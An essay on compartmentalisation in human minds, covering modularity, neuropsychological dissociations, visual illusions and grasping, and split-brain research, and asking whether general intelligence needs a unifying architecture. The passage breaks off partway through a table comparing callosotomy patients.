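# Compartmentalisation in human minds and whether general intelligence needs a unifying architecture

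## What compartments and a unifying architecture are

The Müller-Lyer illusion, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889, is a drawing of two lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. The fins on one line spread outwards past its ends, while those on the other fold back to form arrowheads. The line with the spreading fins looks longer, even to a viewer who has measured both lines with a ruler and is fully convinced that they are equal.

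Discussions of how minds are built often start from the illusion. Much of the activity in a human mind takes place in parts that are to some degree separate. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how separate the parts are and what brings their results together. This question now has practical importance for people who build artificial systems, because they can choose whether to include a component that connects the others. A *unifying architecture* is a standing arrangement through which the separate parts of a system share information or settle conflicts. Whether general intelligence needs one depends a good deal on what counts as a separate part, as connecting the parts, and as general intelligence.

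### Encapsulation and the marks of a module

In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) took the illusion as evidence that vision uses only part of what a person knows. He called this *informational encapsulation*, meaning that a system cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind, even when that information is relevant. His example was the blink reflex. You may be certain that an old friend would never poke you in the eye, but you still blink if the friend's finger comes close enough and fast enough, because the reflex cannot use your belief about the friend.

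Unlike a blink, perception involves inference. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, argued that a perception typically contains more information than the stimulus that prompts it, so the perceiver must be adding some. He disagreed with early cognitive psychologists, who tended to conclude that perception could therefore draw on anything the perceiver knows. Inference requires access to some background knowledge, but not to all of it, and the illusion counts against full access because it persists even when the perceiver knows the lines are equal. On this view, a perceptual system is something like a special-purpose computer with a private database. It can use its current input and the contents of the database, but not everything that the rest of the mind can use. Wanting the lines to look equal has as little effect as knowing that they are, which Fodor thought was useful because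 an animal that saw what it hoped to see would soon die.

Some researchers doubt that the illusion is a fixed feature of vision. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 societies and reported that some groups, among them San foragers in the Kalahari, hardly saw it. They suggested that growing up among carpentered corners strengthens or even produces the effect. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, dispute both the field data and the explanation. They point out that guppies see the illusion too. Guppies that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the line with the spreading fins when the lines were equal. The dispute matters less for encapsulation than it might seem, because any effect of growing up among square rooms would take years to develop. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich, who pressed the cultural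 objection against Fodor in 2006, conceded that the findings do not show a belief immediately changing what an adult sees.

Some of the more immediate evidence has held up poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised 2025) describes an experiment in which people who threw a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who threw a light one. The effect vanished when a later study told people to report only how far away the target looked, so the effort had probably changed their judgement rather than their vision. Speech offers a better case against strict encapsulation. When experimenters replaced the first sound of a word with a noise, listeners filled in "wheel" before "is on the axle" and "peel" before "is on the orange". Encapsulation therefore looks like a matter of degree, and Fodor himself described the amount of our knowledge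 that affects how we see as "at most, less than all of it".

Fodor recognised a module by nine marks, the most important of which was encapsulation. A system counted as a module if it had most of them to an interesting extent. The philosopher Peter Carruthers wanted to extend modules to reasoning and planning, a thesis known as massive modularity, and in 2006 he gave up most of the list.

| Fodor's mark | What it means | What Carruthers did with it |
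|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system handles a narrow range of inputs, such as faces or sentences | Kept at first, then dropped |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever its input arrives; English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise | Kept at first, then dropped |
| Limited central accessibility | The person cannot observe or report its intermediate steps | Kept |
| Fast processing | It finishes in about half a second or less | Dropped |
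| Informational encapsulation | It cannot use information stored elsewhere | Dropped in this strict form; a module may use some outside information, but not all |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are cheap to compute and use concepts like "dog", not "proton" | Dropped |
| Fixed neural architecture | It runs on particular, dedicated brain tissue | Loosened, so that modules can share parts |
| Characteristic breakdowns | Damage can remove it and leave other abilities alone | Kept |
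| Characteristic development | It matures on a typical schedule, largely from innate causes | Dropped |

Other authors keep different parts of the list. Max Coltheart (1999), in *Modularity and cognition*, defined modules by domain specificity alone and left every other property to be tested case by case. Butterfill (2007), in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, collected more of these positions. Brian Scholl and Alan Leslie hold that encapsulation is the essence of a module, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson deny that modules need it, and Annette Karmiloff-Smith thinks innateness is a separate matter. Butterfill objects that a list of properties cannot settle such disagreements, because it doesn't explain why the properties should occur together.

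A module, in the broad sense, is a part of a mind or network that does a particular job and is partly independent of the other parts. This sense is the useful one for comparing brains with artificial networks, and it leaves open whether a module is also encapsulated.

### Three things called compartmentalisation

Writers use "compartmentalisation" for separate processing, for restricted access to information, and for beliefs or goals that do not interact. Each can occur without the others, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

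Separate processing means that different parts of a system do different jobs. In the visual cortex, for example, one area is a candidate for a colour system and another for a motion system. This separation doesn't prevent the parts from sharing their results freely, just as two departments of a firm can do different work and read each other's files.

Access is restricted when information exists somewhere in the system but a part that could use it cannot get it. In *Modularity*, an article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Richard Samuels (2026) distinguishes this kind of restriction, encapsulation, which limits what a mechanism can consult once it has started work, from domain specificity, which limits the inputs it can take in. Butterfill gives an example from Ken Cheng's experiments with rats in the 1980s. Rats use both the shape of a space and its other features for many purposes.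 But a rat that had lost its bearings used only the shape to work out where it was, even when the shape fitted two places equally well and another feature would have told them apart. Cheng proposed a module for location that takes only geometric information. Other researchers have challenged the findings, but the pattern he reported clearly illustrates what restricted access would look like. Information inside a mechanism can also be unavailable to the rest of the system. When someone listens to speech, their brain probably builds many representations of sounds, words and grammar, but they are aware only of the meaning.

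A different sort of failure occurs when a person doesn't combine two beliefs, even though no barrier separates them. Suppose a woman knows that the library closes at noon on Saturdays, knows that today is Saturday, and sets off with her books at two o'clock. She could have recalled either fact if asked, and drawn the conclusion in a second, but she never put the two together. The same can happen with goals, as when someone saves for a house in one frame of mind and spends the savings in another. The Stanford entry makes the related point that a computational system can have unlimited access to a database without ever consulting most of it.

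Fodor confined encapsulation mainly to perception and language, and held that in reasoning, anything a person knows may bear on anything else. This is a claim about what reasoning can draw on, and in practice people may draw on much less. *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on Fodor's book, objects on this point because its writer could not find in his own belief system the integrity that Fodor found in his.

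### Reading architecture from damage

Much of the evidence for separate processing comes from brain injury. A single patient who loses one ability and keeps another does not establish that the two depend on different systems, because both may draw on a shared resource that one needs more of. Suppose that recognising faces needs 80 units of such a resource and recognising objects needs 50. Damage that leaves 40 units would abolish both abilities, but damage that leaves 60 would abolish only face recognition, even though this example has no separate face module.

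On these assumptions, no amount of damage can destroy object recognition but spare face recognition, so a second patient with that reverse pattern would rule out the simple shared-resource explanation. Neuropsychologists call a pair of cases in which each patient has lost the ability the other kept a *double dissociation*.

Even a double dissociation does not prove that there are two modules. Butterfill notes that a module is usually only one of several candidate explanations. Face detection appears to involve at least three distinct brain regions, so a module need not sit in one place. The so-called fusiform face area also responds to cars and birds, so one region may serve several functions. Disorders present from early development produce different patterns from injuries to adult brains, so it is risky to combine the two kinds of patient in one argument. Where the inference to separate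 systems does hold, it concerns only processing, because two systems can break independently and still use each other's information freely when both are intact.

### What there is to integrate

*Integration* means bringing information or goals held in separate parts to bear on one judgement or action. At least three jobs fall under it.

One way to unify compartments is to share information between them. In the McGurk effect, people hear "da" when they watch a mouth say "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", so information from the eyes must have reached whatever process determines what they hear.

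Another is choosing between competing responses. A person has one body and must often do one thing at a time, even when different parts of the mind prompt different actions. The Müller-Lyer illusion shows that this choice can succeed where sharing fails. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Amir and Firestone quote, observed that people who know the illusion can learn to distrust their impression whenever they see fins on a line. Their knowledge then lets them give the right answer, although the lines still look unequal.

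Keeping beliefs consistent is another job, and probably the hardest to do completely. In Butterfill's example, you learn that Sarah missed the conference and conclude that she is ill. Then you learn that she could not resist visiting a cheese factory. The first fact is still true, but it no longer supports your conclusion. To stay consistent, you must notice that the new fact undermines your earlier inference, and almost any fact could undermine almost any belief in this way.

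A system might do one of these jobs well and another badly. A strict priority rule can settle every conflict between responses without sharing any information, and a system can make a fact available everywhere while still holding beliefs that contradict it. The word "standing" matters in the definition of a unifying architecture because, if any connection between two parts counted, every system with connected parts would have one, and the claim that intelligence needs one would be nearly trivial. The claim is interesting if the arrangement must serve many parts and remain available for combinations that nobody planned.

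Information sharing is closely tied to one sense of the word "consciousness". In the 1990s, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished *access consciousness* from *phenomenal consciousness*. Information is access-conscious when a person or system can use it for report, reasoning and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, what it is like to see the two lines or to taste coffee. The two usually occur together in ordinary life, which is why people confuse them, but evidence that information is widely available inside a system is evidence about access and does not by itself establish that the system has experiences.

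### General intelligence, networks and the question itself

*General intelligence* here means the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones that combine knowledge from several domains. This differs from the *general factor*, or *g*, that psychologists use when they study test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is a statistical summary of those positive correlations. In the simplest model, each person's standardised score on a test is that person's *g* multiplied by a weight for the test, plus a remainder specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their weights, so tests with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48.

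*g* therefore describes how people differ from one another. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no correlations from which to extract *g*, though everyone might still be able to cook, do algebra and argue about the law. The correlations also don't directly reveal an architecture, because they might come from one general-purpose mechanism or, as the Stanford entry points out, from components that many specialised mechanisms share.

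A *neural network* is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number, and training adjusts the weights. An *activation* is the number a unit produces for a particular input. A *language model* is a network trained to predict text, and most current ones use a layered design called the *transformer*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each position in the text. This vector is called the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. In *ablation*, researchers delete a component or a direction of activity and see what the model can no longer do. This follows the same reasoning as the study of brain damage and needs the same caution.

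We can now split the question of whether general intelligence needs a unifying architecture into questions that call for different evidence. One is whether general intelligence logically requires such an architecture. A single possible system with general intelligence and no unifying architecture would refute that claim, but examples of brains that have one could not prove it, however many we found.

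The question may instead be whether a unifying architecture helps. Researchers can test this by comparing systems with and without one, or by removing it from a system and measuring the loss. Such an architecture might help a system learn faster or handle unfamiliar problems more reliably without being necessary.

The question may instead be whether training tends to produce a unifying architecture in networks that were not designed with one. To find out, researchers have to look inside trained networks and test whether what they find performs integration. A positive answer would show what training tends to produce, but not that general intelligence needs a unifying architecture, because training can also produce a solution that is merely convenient for the task and the materials available.

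## Separate systems in vision and memory

A simple shared resource cannot explain the pattern of loss in a man known to researchers as C.K. After a head injury in a road accident, he could not recognise common objects by sight and had great trouble reading. In nineteen experiments reported in 1997, Morris Moscovitch, Gordon Winocur and Marlene Behrmann found that he recognised upright faces normally. When he looked at Giuseppe Arcimboldo's sixteenth-century portraits of heads made up of fruit and vegetables, he saw the heads but could not pick out the fruit.

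People with *prosopagnosia*, or face blindness, have the opposite problem. One of them, W.J., took up sheep farming after a series of strokes. McNeil and Warrington found in 1993 that he had learned to tell his sheep apart by their faces, although he still could not recognise people he knew. Cases like C.K.'s are very rare. He did much worse than other people when the faces were upside down, so he may have kept an ability to take in a familiar upright arrangement as a whole, rather than a system for faces as such. Recognising faces depends on this ability more than recognising most objects does.

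As with vision, one kind of memory can be lost while another survives. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy who is known in the literature as H.M. After the operation he could form almost no lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. Everyone finds this hard at first, because the hand seems to go the wrong way. H.M. made fewer and fewer errors over three days of practice, although he did not remember having done the task before.

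Other people with amnesia also learn skills, as H.M. did, and some patients show the reverse pattern. Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire (1996) had patients predict the weather from cards that gave only rough clues. Patients with amnesia gradually improved but remembered little about the session, while patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the session but failed to improve.

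H.M.'s case is good evidence for separate processing, but poor evidence that his motor skill was cut off from the rest of his mind. Healthy people can't put much of a motor skill into words either, but unlike H.M., they remember practising it.

### Posting a card through a slot

A woman called D.F. provides a better case for restricted access. In 1988, aged 34, she nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Afterwards she could still see colours and textures fairly well, but *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reports that she could not identify even the simplest geometric shapes.

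In the best-known test, Milner and colleagues set a large slot in an upright disc at random angles. According to *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, D.F.'s reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the real one. She also failed when she had to match the angle with a card while keeping her arm still, so her trouble was not just with words. But when she reached out to post her hand or a card through the slot, she had no difficulty, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position. The result was the same with wooden blocks of equal area but different widths. She could not tell a square block from an oblong one, or show a block's width with her finger and thumb, but when she picked one up, her grip opened in proportion to its width before she touched it.

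Melvyn Goodale and David Milner based a theory on this in 1992. Visual information leaves the first visual areas of the cortex along two routes. The *ventral stream* runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe and, on their theory, produces what we consciously see and recognise. The *dorsal stream* runs to the back of the parietal lobe and guides movements. D.F. had damage on both sides of the brain in a ventral area that helps recognise objects. Patients with *optic ataxia*, who usually have dorsal damage, can describe an object well but reach for it badly, which completes the double dissociation.

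The theory relies heavily on one woman. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* counted more than 45 published studies that compared her perception with her visually guided movements. Her injury also complicates the theory, because scans show damage to a dorsal area on both sides of her brain as well, and she reaches badly for targets away from the centre of her gaze. Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 new control participants. Her grip on the blocks was within the normal range, but she was slightly worse than the controls at posting cards and chose poorer places to grip irregular pebble-like shapes. The gap between her actions and her reports was still far larger than any control's. Whitwell and colleagues pooled several studies of block grasping and found a modest deficit there as well, while her estimates of width stayed at chance.

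The neuropsychologist Thomas Schenk proposed that touch was helping D.F. He used a mirror to show her a block that wasn't where it appeared to be, so her fingers closed on air, and her grip no longer matched the block's width. Schenk concluded that her vision was too poor to guide her hand unless she could feel objects and correct herself on later attempts. Whitwell and colleagues reply that reaching for an object you can't touch is a pretended grasp, which relies on conscious perception. They have some independent support for this. Healthy people's grips also change in the mirror task and come to resemble their estimates of size. And when D.F. has to show how she would have picked up a real block two seconds after someone removes it, her grip no longer matches its width, while healthy people's grips still match after thirty seconds. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder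 to refute, because any failed grasp can be explained as a pretended one.

Another of Schenk's findings is a bigger problem for the theory. According to *Sharing the World* (2025), D.F. could judge which of two dots was nearer to her finger, but not which was nearer to a cross. Both are perceptual judgements, so a split between perception and action doesn't explain the difference. She may instead have kept information about where things are relative to her hand and lost information about where they are relative to each other. Either way, some visual information in her brain could guide certain responses but not others that needed it.

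### Blindsight

People with *blindsight* respond to things in a part of the visual field where they say they see nothing, usually after damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes. Some of the early evidence came from a monkey named Helen, who seemed completely blind a year after Lawrence Weiskrantz removed her primary visual cortex. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), Nicholas Humphrey, who was Weiskrantz's doctoral student at the time, describes sitting and playing with her. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple in his hand. Seven years later she could run around obstacles in an arena and pick up peanuts from the floor. An older pathway, from the eye to the midbrain, had survived the operation.

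In 1974 Weiskrantz and colleagues described a man with blindsight, D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex to surgery. He denied seeing anything in the affected area, but when made to guess, he could point to lights there and tell lines of different orientation apart well above chance. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that such patients have faint, degraded experiences and are too cautious to call them seeing. If he is right, blindsight is weaker evidence of unconscious vision than most textbooks suppose. The patients' remaining abilities would still show that some visually guided behaviour can continue after the main cortical route is lost.

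### Whether illusions fool the hand

Evidence from damaged brains would be stronger if healthy people showed a similar split, and for a while they seemed to. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an equal disc surrounded by large ones. Aglioti, Desouza and Goodale (1995), in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, put thin discs in the centres of two such figures and asked 14 people to pick one up. The illusion strongly affected their judgements of size, but the width of their grip before they touched the disc depended mostly on its true size.

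The illusion still affected grip, changing it by 1.6 mm, compared with 2.5 mm for judgements. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* points out that people often cite the experiment as proof that the hand is immune, even though the effect on grip was about 65 per cent of the effect on perception.

Franz, Gegenfurtner and colleagues, in *Grasping Visual Illusions* (2000), traced the remaining difference to the tasks. Participants had compared the two discs with each other, with both illusions present, but had grasped only one disc at a time. When Franz and colleagues showed 26 people a single figure, the illusion affected grip and judgement equally. In a further experiment, they also found that comparing two figures directly produces an illusion about 50 per cent larger than the sum of each figure's separate effect. Increasing a grip effect of 1.6 mm by half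 gives 2.4 mm, almost exactly the effect on perception in the original experiment.

Defenders of the theory suggested instead that the hand might treat the surrounding circles as obstacles, opening wider when the gap around the disc is too narrow for the fingers. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, tested this with 144 people in four laboratories. A journal had reviewed and accepted their design before they collected any data. They varied the size of the circles and their distance from the disc separately, so that the two explanations predicted opposite results. If the hand treats the circles as obstacles, large circles close to the disc should widen the grip more than small circles far away. The average grip was narrower with the large, close circles, at 68.0 mm against 68.5 mm, as expected if the hand follows the illusion.

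To compare tasks fairly, they also had to correct for how strongly each response changes with real size. If a disc grows by 1 mm, people who show its size with finger and thumb, without seeing their hand, widen the gap by about 1.6 mm, while their grip in a real grasp widens by only about 0.9 mm. The raw numbers would therefore exaggerate an illusion in one task and shrink it in the other. The remedy is to divide each raw effect by the slope for that task:

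corrected effect = raw effect ÷ change in response per millimetre of real size

After this correction, the illusion was about as large for grasping as for judgement. Kopiske and colleagues also gave each participant two discs that differed in real size by about 4 per cent on average but were meant to look equal inside their circles. Grips and judgements both differed by about 1 per cent between the two discs, which suggests that people's grips followed the size they saw.

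According to Kopiske and colleagues in *Do visual illusions affect grasping?* (2016), Whitwell and Goodale then accepted that a single figure affects grasp and judgement alike, and that obstacles don't explain the effect. But they argued that only a display with two figures could test the theory. Kopiske and colleagues objected that Goodale's group had earlier used single figures to test it.

The fallback position has since gained some support. In *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023) showed 24 students two figures side by side. Participants either grasped one disc or showed its size with finger and thumb, so both tasks involved one disc at a time. Even after the slope correction, the illusion affected participants' estimates but not their grip, which followed the disc's real size. The researchers also tracked eye movements and found no sign that people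 had escaped the illusion by looking only at the disc they were about to grasp. This is a fair answer to the complaint about mismatched tasks, though the study is much smaller than the four-laboratory one and comes from the theory's supporters.

Other illusions fit the theory better. Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020), in *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, used one that changed judgements of size by about 10 per cent but had no effect on grasping. They suggest that the Ebbinghaus figure is unusual because it also shifts where the edges of the disc appear to be, and the fingers aim for edges. *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping* (2020) reports an experiment with large objects in which the shorter object looked longer. People still opened their hands wider for the longer object (260 mm) than for the shorter one (253 mm). When they only estimated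 the sizes, they judged the shorter one to be longer (215 mm against 205 mm). The hollow-face illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face, affects apparent distance. Henke (2024), in *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams*, describes an experiment in which people flicked a small magnet off such a mask. They marked the magnet's position where it appeared to be, but when they flicked it, their fingers went to where it really was.

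So the slogan about the eye and the hand is wrong for the single Ebbinghaus figure and roughly right for some other displays. Nobody has a settled explanation of which displays affect grasping, or how. *Perception—Action dissociations depend on factors that affect multisensory processing* (2024) reports that an illusion affected grasping in some conditions, had no effect in others, and pushed the grip the opposite way in others still. There is also little reason to think that vision is more accurate when it guides the hand. A 2019 study by Frederic Göhringer and colleagues found that grasping distinguishes sizes less accurately than perception does. In August 2026 they corrected some mislabelled data and said their conclusions stood.

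### A double dissociation in a network without modules

David Plaut showed in 1995 that a system can produce a double dissociation without a part devoted to either ability. He studied a simulated neural network that he and Tim Shallice had built earlier, which read words by way of their meanings. One set of connections turned letters into a rough pattern of meaning. Another set, the clean-up connections, pulled that pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. The network learned concrete words such as "bed" and abstract words such as "fact" together, and its design did not separate them.

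Plaut then damaged the network's connections from letters to meaning, which hurt abstract words more. Concrete words had richer meanings in this network, so the clean-up connections could often recover them from a poor start. Severe damage to the clean-up connections hurt concrete words more, because those words had come to depend on that correction. A neuropsychologist who tested the two damaged networks as patients might have wrongly concluded that concrete and abstract words had separate modules.

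One reply is that the two injuries were in different places that did different jobs. On this view, the double dissociation did reveal a division of labour, and the mistake would be to name the parts after the words affected. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater, who also damaged networks in the same year, argued that double dissociations tend to disappear in networks with no division of labour once the networks are large enough that a few units can't matter much. So a double dissociation still supports inferring some kind of specialisation, but inferring a particular module requires other evidence, such as how C.K. handles upside-down faces.

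Plaut's other point is harder to answer. When he damaged his network many times, with the same size and kind of lesion, the effects varied by chance, and a few were quite unlike the average. Researchers write papers about striking patients rather than random ones, so a single extraordinary case is weaker evidence than it seems. This problem applies more to C.K. and D.F. than to amnesia, where many patients show the same pattern.

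### Brain regions with several jobs

In 2010, Michael Anderson challenged the idea that separate mental abilities occupy separate brain regions. He argued that evolution and learning constantly put existing regions to new uses, so most regions of any size contribute to tasks in several domains. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Broca's area, which researchers once thought was devoted to producing speech, also helps people recognise actions, put them in order and imagine movements. If this is typical, few brain regions are devoted to a single ability.

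However, brain imaging can overstate the overlap. A region may be active during a task that does not need it, and two groups of cells that do different jobs may be too close together for a scanner to separate. Anderson's view also allows for another kind of specialisation, in which a region might always perform the same operation, such as putting items in sequence, that speech, gesture and planning all use. Each specialised part would then do something narrower than "language" or "face recognition", and each ability would draw on a combination of parts. Damage could still cause selective losses, since no two abilities need exactly the same combination. The overlap is therefore strong evidence against each ability having its own dedicated brain region, but hardly any evidence against different parts of the brain doing different work.

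### Whether belief alters what people see

Other critics accept that vision is a distinct system but deny that it is closed to the rest of the mind. Many experiments since the 1940s seem to show that beliefs and desires affect perception. People report that desirable objects look closer, that a face they take to be Black looks darker than an equally bright face they take to be white, and that a grey picture of a banana looks slightly yellow.

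Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed this literature in 2016 and concluded that none of it establishes that thought affects sight itself. They argue largely by listing ordinary ways in which such experiments go wrong. Participants may report a judgement, as the ball-throwers probably did, or guess the hypothesis and oblige the experimenter. Golfers who are putting well report larger holes, but this may be because they are attending to the hole, and attention can make an object look larger. Firestone and Scholl also blurred the pictures of faces until many viewers thought that both showed people of the same race. Those viewers still called the same face darker, so the cause was probably some difference between the pictures themselves.

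Their critics answer that people's desires and beliefs control their attention, so setting attention aside wins the argument by definition. This seems partly right. If I look for my keys on the table because I believe they are there, my belief changes what I see, but only by changing where I look, much as turning my head would. Attention to a colour or to one of two overlapping objects is harder to set aside, because it can change how the brain processes an image while the eyes stay still. Firestone and Scholl have a strong case against most of the individual experiments, but a weaker one for the claim that desires and beliefs never influence what people see.

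Sound can affect what people see, even if what they believe or know does not. When a single flash comes with two beeps, people often see two flashes. Speech perception might be one system that uses both eyes and ears, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no plausible candidate for a single specialised system that handles flashes and beeps.

### How strong a separation

The evidence is strongest for separate processing. The parts that process faces can fail independently of those that process objects, and the same is true of the parts behind skills and memories of events. The objections from networks and neural reuse mostly change what we should call these parts and where we should look for them. Henke usefully distinguishes two claims that illusion experiments could support: that the hand and conscious sight use different representations of the same object, and that different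 systems produce those representations. He thinks the experiments strongly support the first claim but only moderately support the second, since one system could produce two estimates for two purposes. "Strongly" seems a little generous given the Ebbinghaus results, but the other illusions and D.F. make it hard to believe that a single estimate of size or distance serves both the hand and conscious sight.

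Fully encapsulated modules are a much worse fit. *Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams* (2025), a study of another patient with visual agnosia, notes that Goodale and Milner themselves came to see the two streams as interacting rather than sharply divided, and that parts of the dorsal stream use colour to prepare actions. Ordinary behaviour needs that interaction. To drink from a mug, a person has to recognise it among the other things on the table and shape a hand to fit the handle of that same mug.

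## What happens when the halves of the brain are disconnected

One operation for epilepsy comes close to disconnecting two parts of the brain without damaging either, which hardly any injury does. The two halves of the brain, or *hemispheres*, exchange information mainly through the *corpus callosum*, a thick bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, according to *Qualitative and quantitative analysis of the callosal projections*. Seizures can spread through it from one hemisphere to the other, so since 1940 surgeons have cut it in some people whose epilepsy had not responded to other treatment. The operation, called a *callosotomy*, is now rare.

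People who have had the operation seem surprisingly normal. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) report in *Split-Brain* that patients say they feel unchanged, and one of the early surgeons, Joseph Bogen, remarked on their "social ordinariness". In daily life both hemispheres usually get the same information, because people move their eyes and hear themselves speak. An experimenter has to keep information from reaching both hemispheres to reveal the operation's effects.

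To test vision in split-brain patients, researchers ask them to look at a central dot while a picture appears to one side, too briefly for the eyes to move to it. The picture goes to the hemisphere opposite the side where it appears. In a healthy brain, the corpus callosum then passes the information to the other hemisphere. Each hemisphere also mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere produces speech. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found that patients could name pictures shown on the right but often denied seeing anything on the left, even as their left hand picked out the matching object.

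Touch works in a similar way. The psychologist Michael Miller, interviewed in *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), gives the example of a patient holding a comb with their eyes closed. If the comb is in their left hand, the patient can't say what it is, but will run it through their hair when asked to use it.

### The shovel and the chicken shed

In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a teenage patient, P.S., two pictures at once. A chicken's claw on the right reached his left hemisphere, and a snowy scene on the left reached his right hemisphere. P.S. was then asked to pick matching pictures from a set in full view. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, both sensible choices.

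Gazzaniga and LeDoux asked P.S. why he had picked the two cards. He answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had information about the claw and both cards, but not about the snow. The accurate answer would have been that he didn't know why he had chosen the shovel. Gazzaniga and LeDoux stressed that he offered his explanation as a fact and not as a guess. Gazzaniga later called the process that produces such explanations the *left-hemisphere interpreter*.

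This is one trial with one unusual patient, whose right hemisphere understood more language than most. But *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in a woman called T.J., who had to copy patterns with coloured blocks. Using her right hand, she couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly got five of the six patterns right.

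People with intact brains also give false reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly make someone choose that way, much as an onlooker would.

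Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. Their 120 participants saw pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had really chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice the swaps *choice blindness*.

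The cause can't be quite the same as it was for P.S., because the participants had seen both faces a moment earlier and nothing prevented that information from reaching speech. They either failed to remember the face or didn't compare it with the one in their hand. In each case, though, a person gave a fluent explanation without the information needed to get it right. So people's coherent accounts of their own behaviour are only weak evidence that the processes behind that behaviour shared information. The same caution applies to a language model's account of how it did a sum.

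### Answers from the "wrong" hand

In the textbook description, a split-brain patient can respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or in speech. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut and found that this wasn't always true. The patients could report that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and could identify it and judge its position and orientation well above chance. They could respond with either hand or in speech, including on trials where they felt very confident. But they couldn't compare something on the left with something on the right.

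Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers. On this view, a single person sees the whole visual field and controls the whole body, but can't combine the two halves of the scene.

Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that the hemispheres may have been signalling to each other through the body, which they call *cross-cueing*. In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) suggest that a tiny movement of the eyes or face, too small for an observer to notice, could indicate where a stimulus was. The best example is an older patient, L.B., who could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left. His response time rose by a steady amount with each larger number, and he explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". A patient choosing between only two numbers was also 200 to 300 milliseconds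 slower when they appeared on the left.

Pinto and colleagues objected that their patients located things just as fast with either hand, which leaves little time for cueing. Volz and colleagues reply that the patients had had many years to practise, and that a hemisphere may be able to steer the arm on its own side well enough for simple pointing, so that no information has to cross. The second reply is more convincing, but it doesn't explain the spoken answers. Reaction times for those answers would have helped to decide the matter, but Pinto and colleagues did not report them. The two groups also disagree about the results themselves. According to Volz and colleagues, only a stimulus's location, not its identity, reached the other hemisphere.

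Michael Corballis and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the information travels through connections below the cortex, which the surgeon leaves intact. This fits what patients can and can't do. Corballis (2010) notes that they fail to match letters, colours or even brightness and size across the midline. Yet de Haan and colleagues describe patients who could tell whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. Patients can also see a dot seem to jump from one side to the other. One would expect the older visual pathway through the midbrain, which let the monkey Helen get around without her primary visual cortex, to carry information about position and movement. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both.

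The three explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different tasks. All three allow for some integration after a complete cut, so "disconnected" is too strong for these patients.

### One centimetre of fibres

An operation that was stopped early tested how much of the corpus callosum the hemispheres need to share information. A surgeon in Germany meant to cut all of it in a young man called B.T., but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. About a centimetre remained at the back, in a part called the *splenium*. Anatomists usually describe the fibres in the splenium as connecting visual areas, and those further forward as serving touch and other functions. B.T.'s hemispheres should therefore have been able to share what he saw, but not what he felt by touch.

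Bekir and colleagues compared him with three patients who had had a complete callosotomy. The second row of scores in the table is a control, since a patient can indicate a touch with the hand that was touched without the hemispheres exchanging information. The other scores depend on that exchange.

| Test | B.T. (1 cm left) | T.J. | L.J. | N.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | No result | 2 of 5 |
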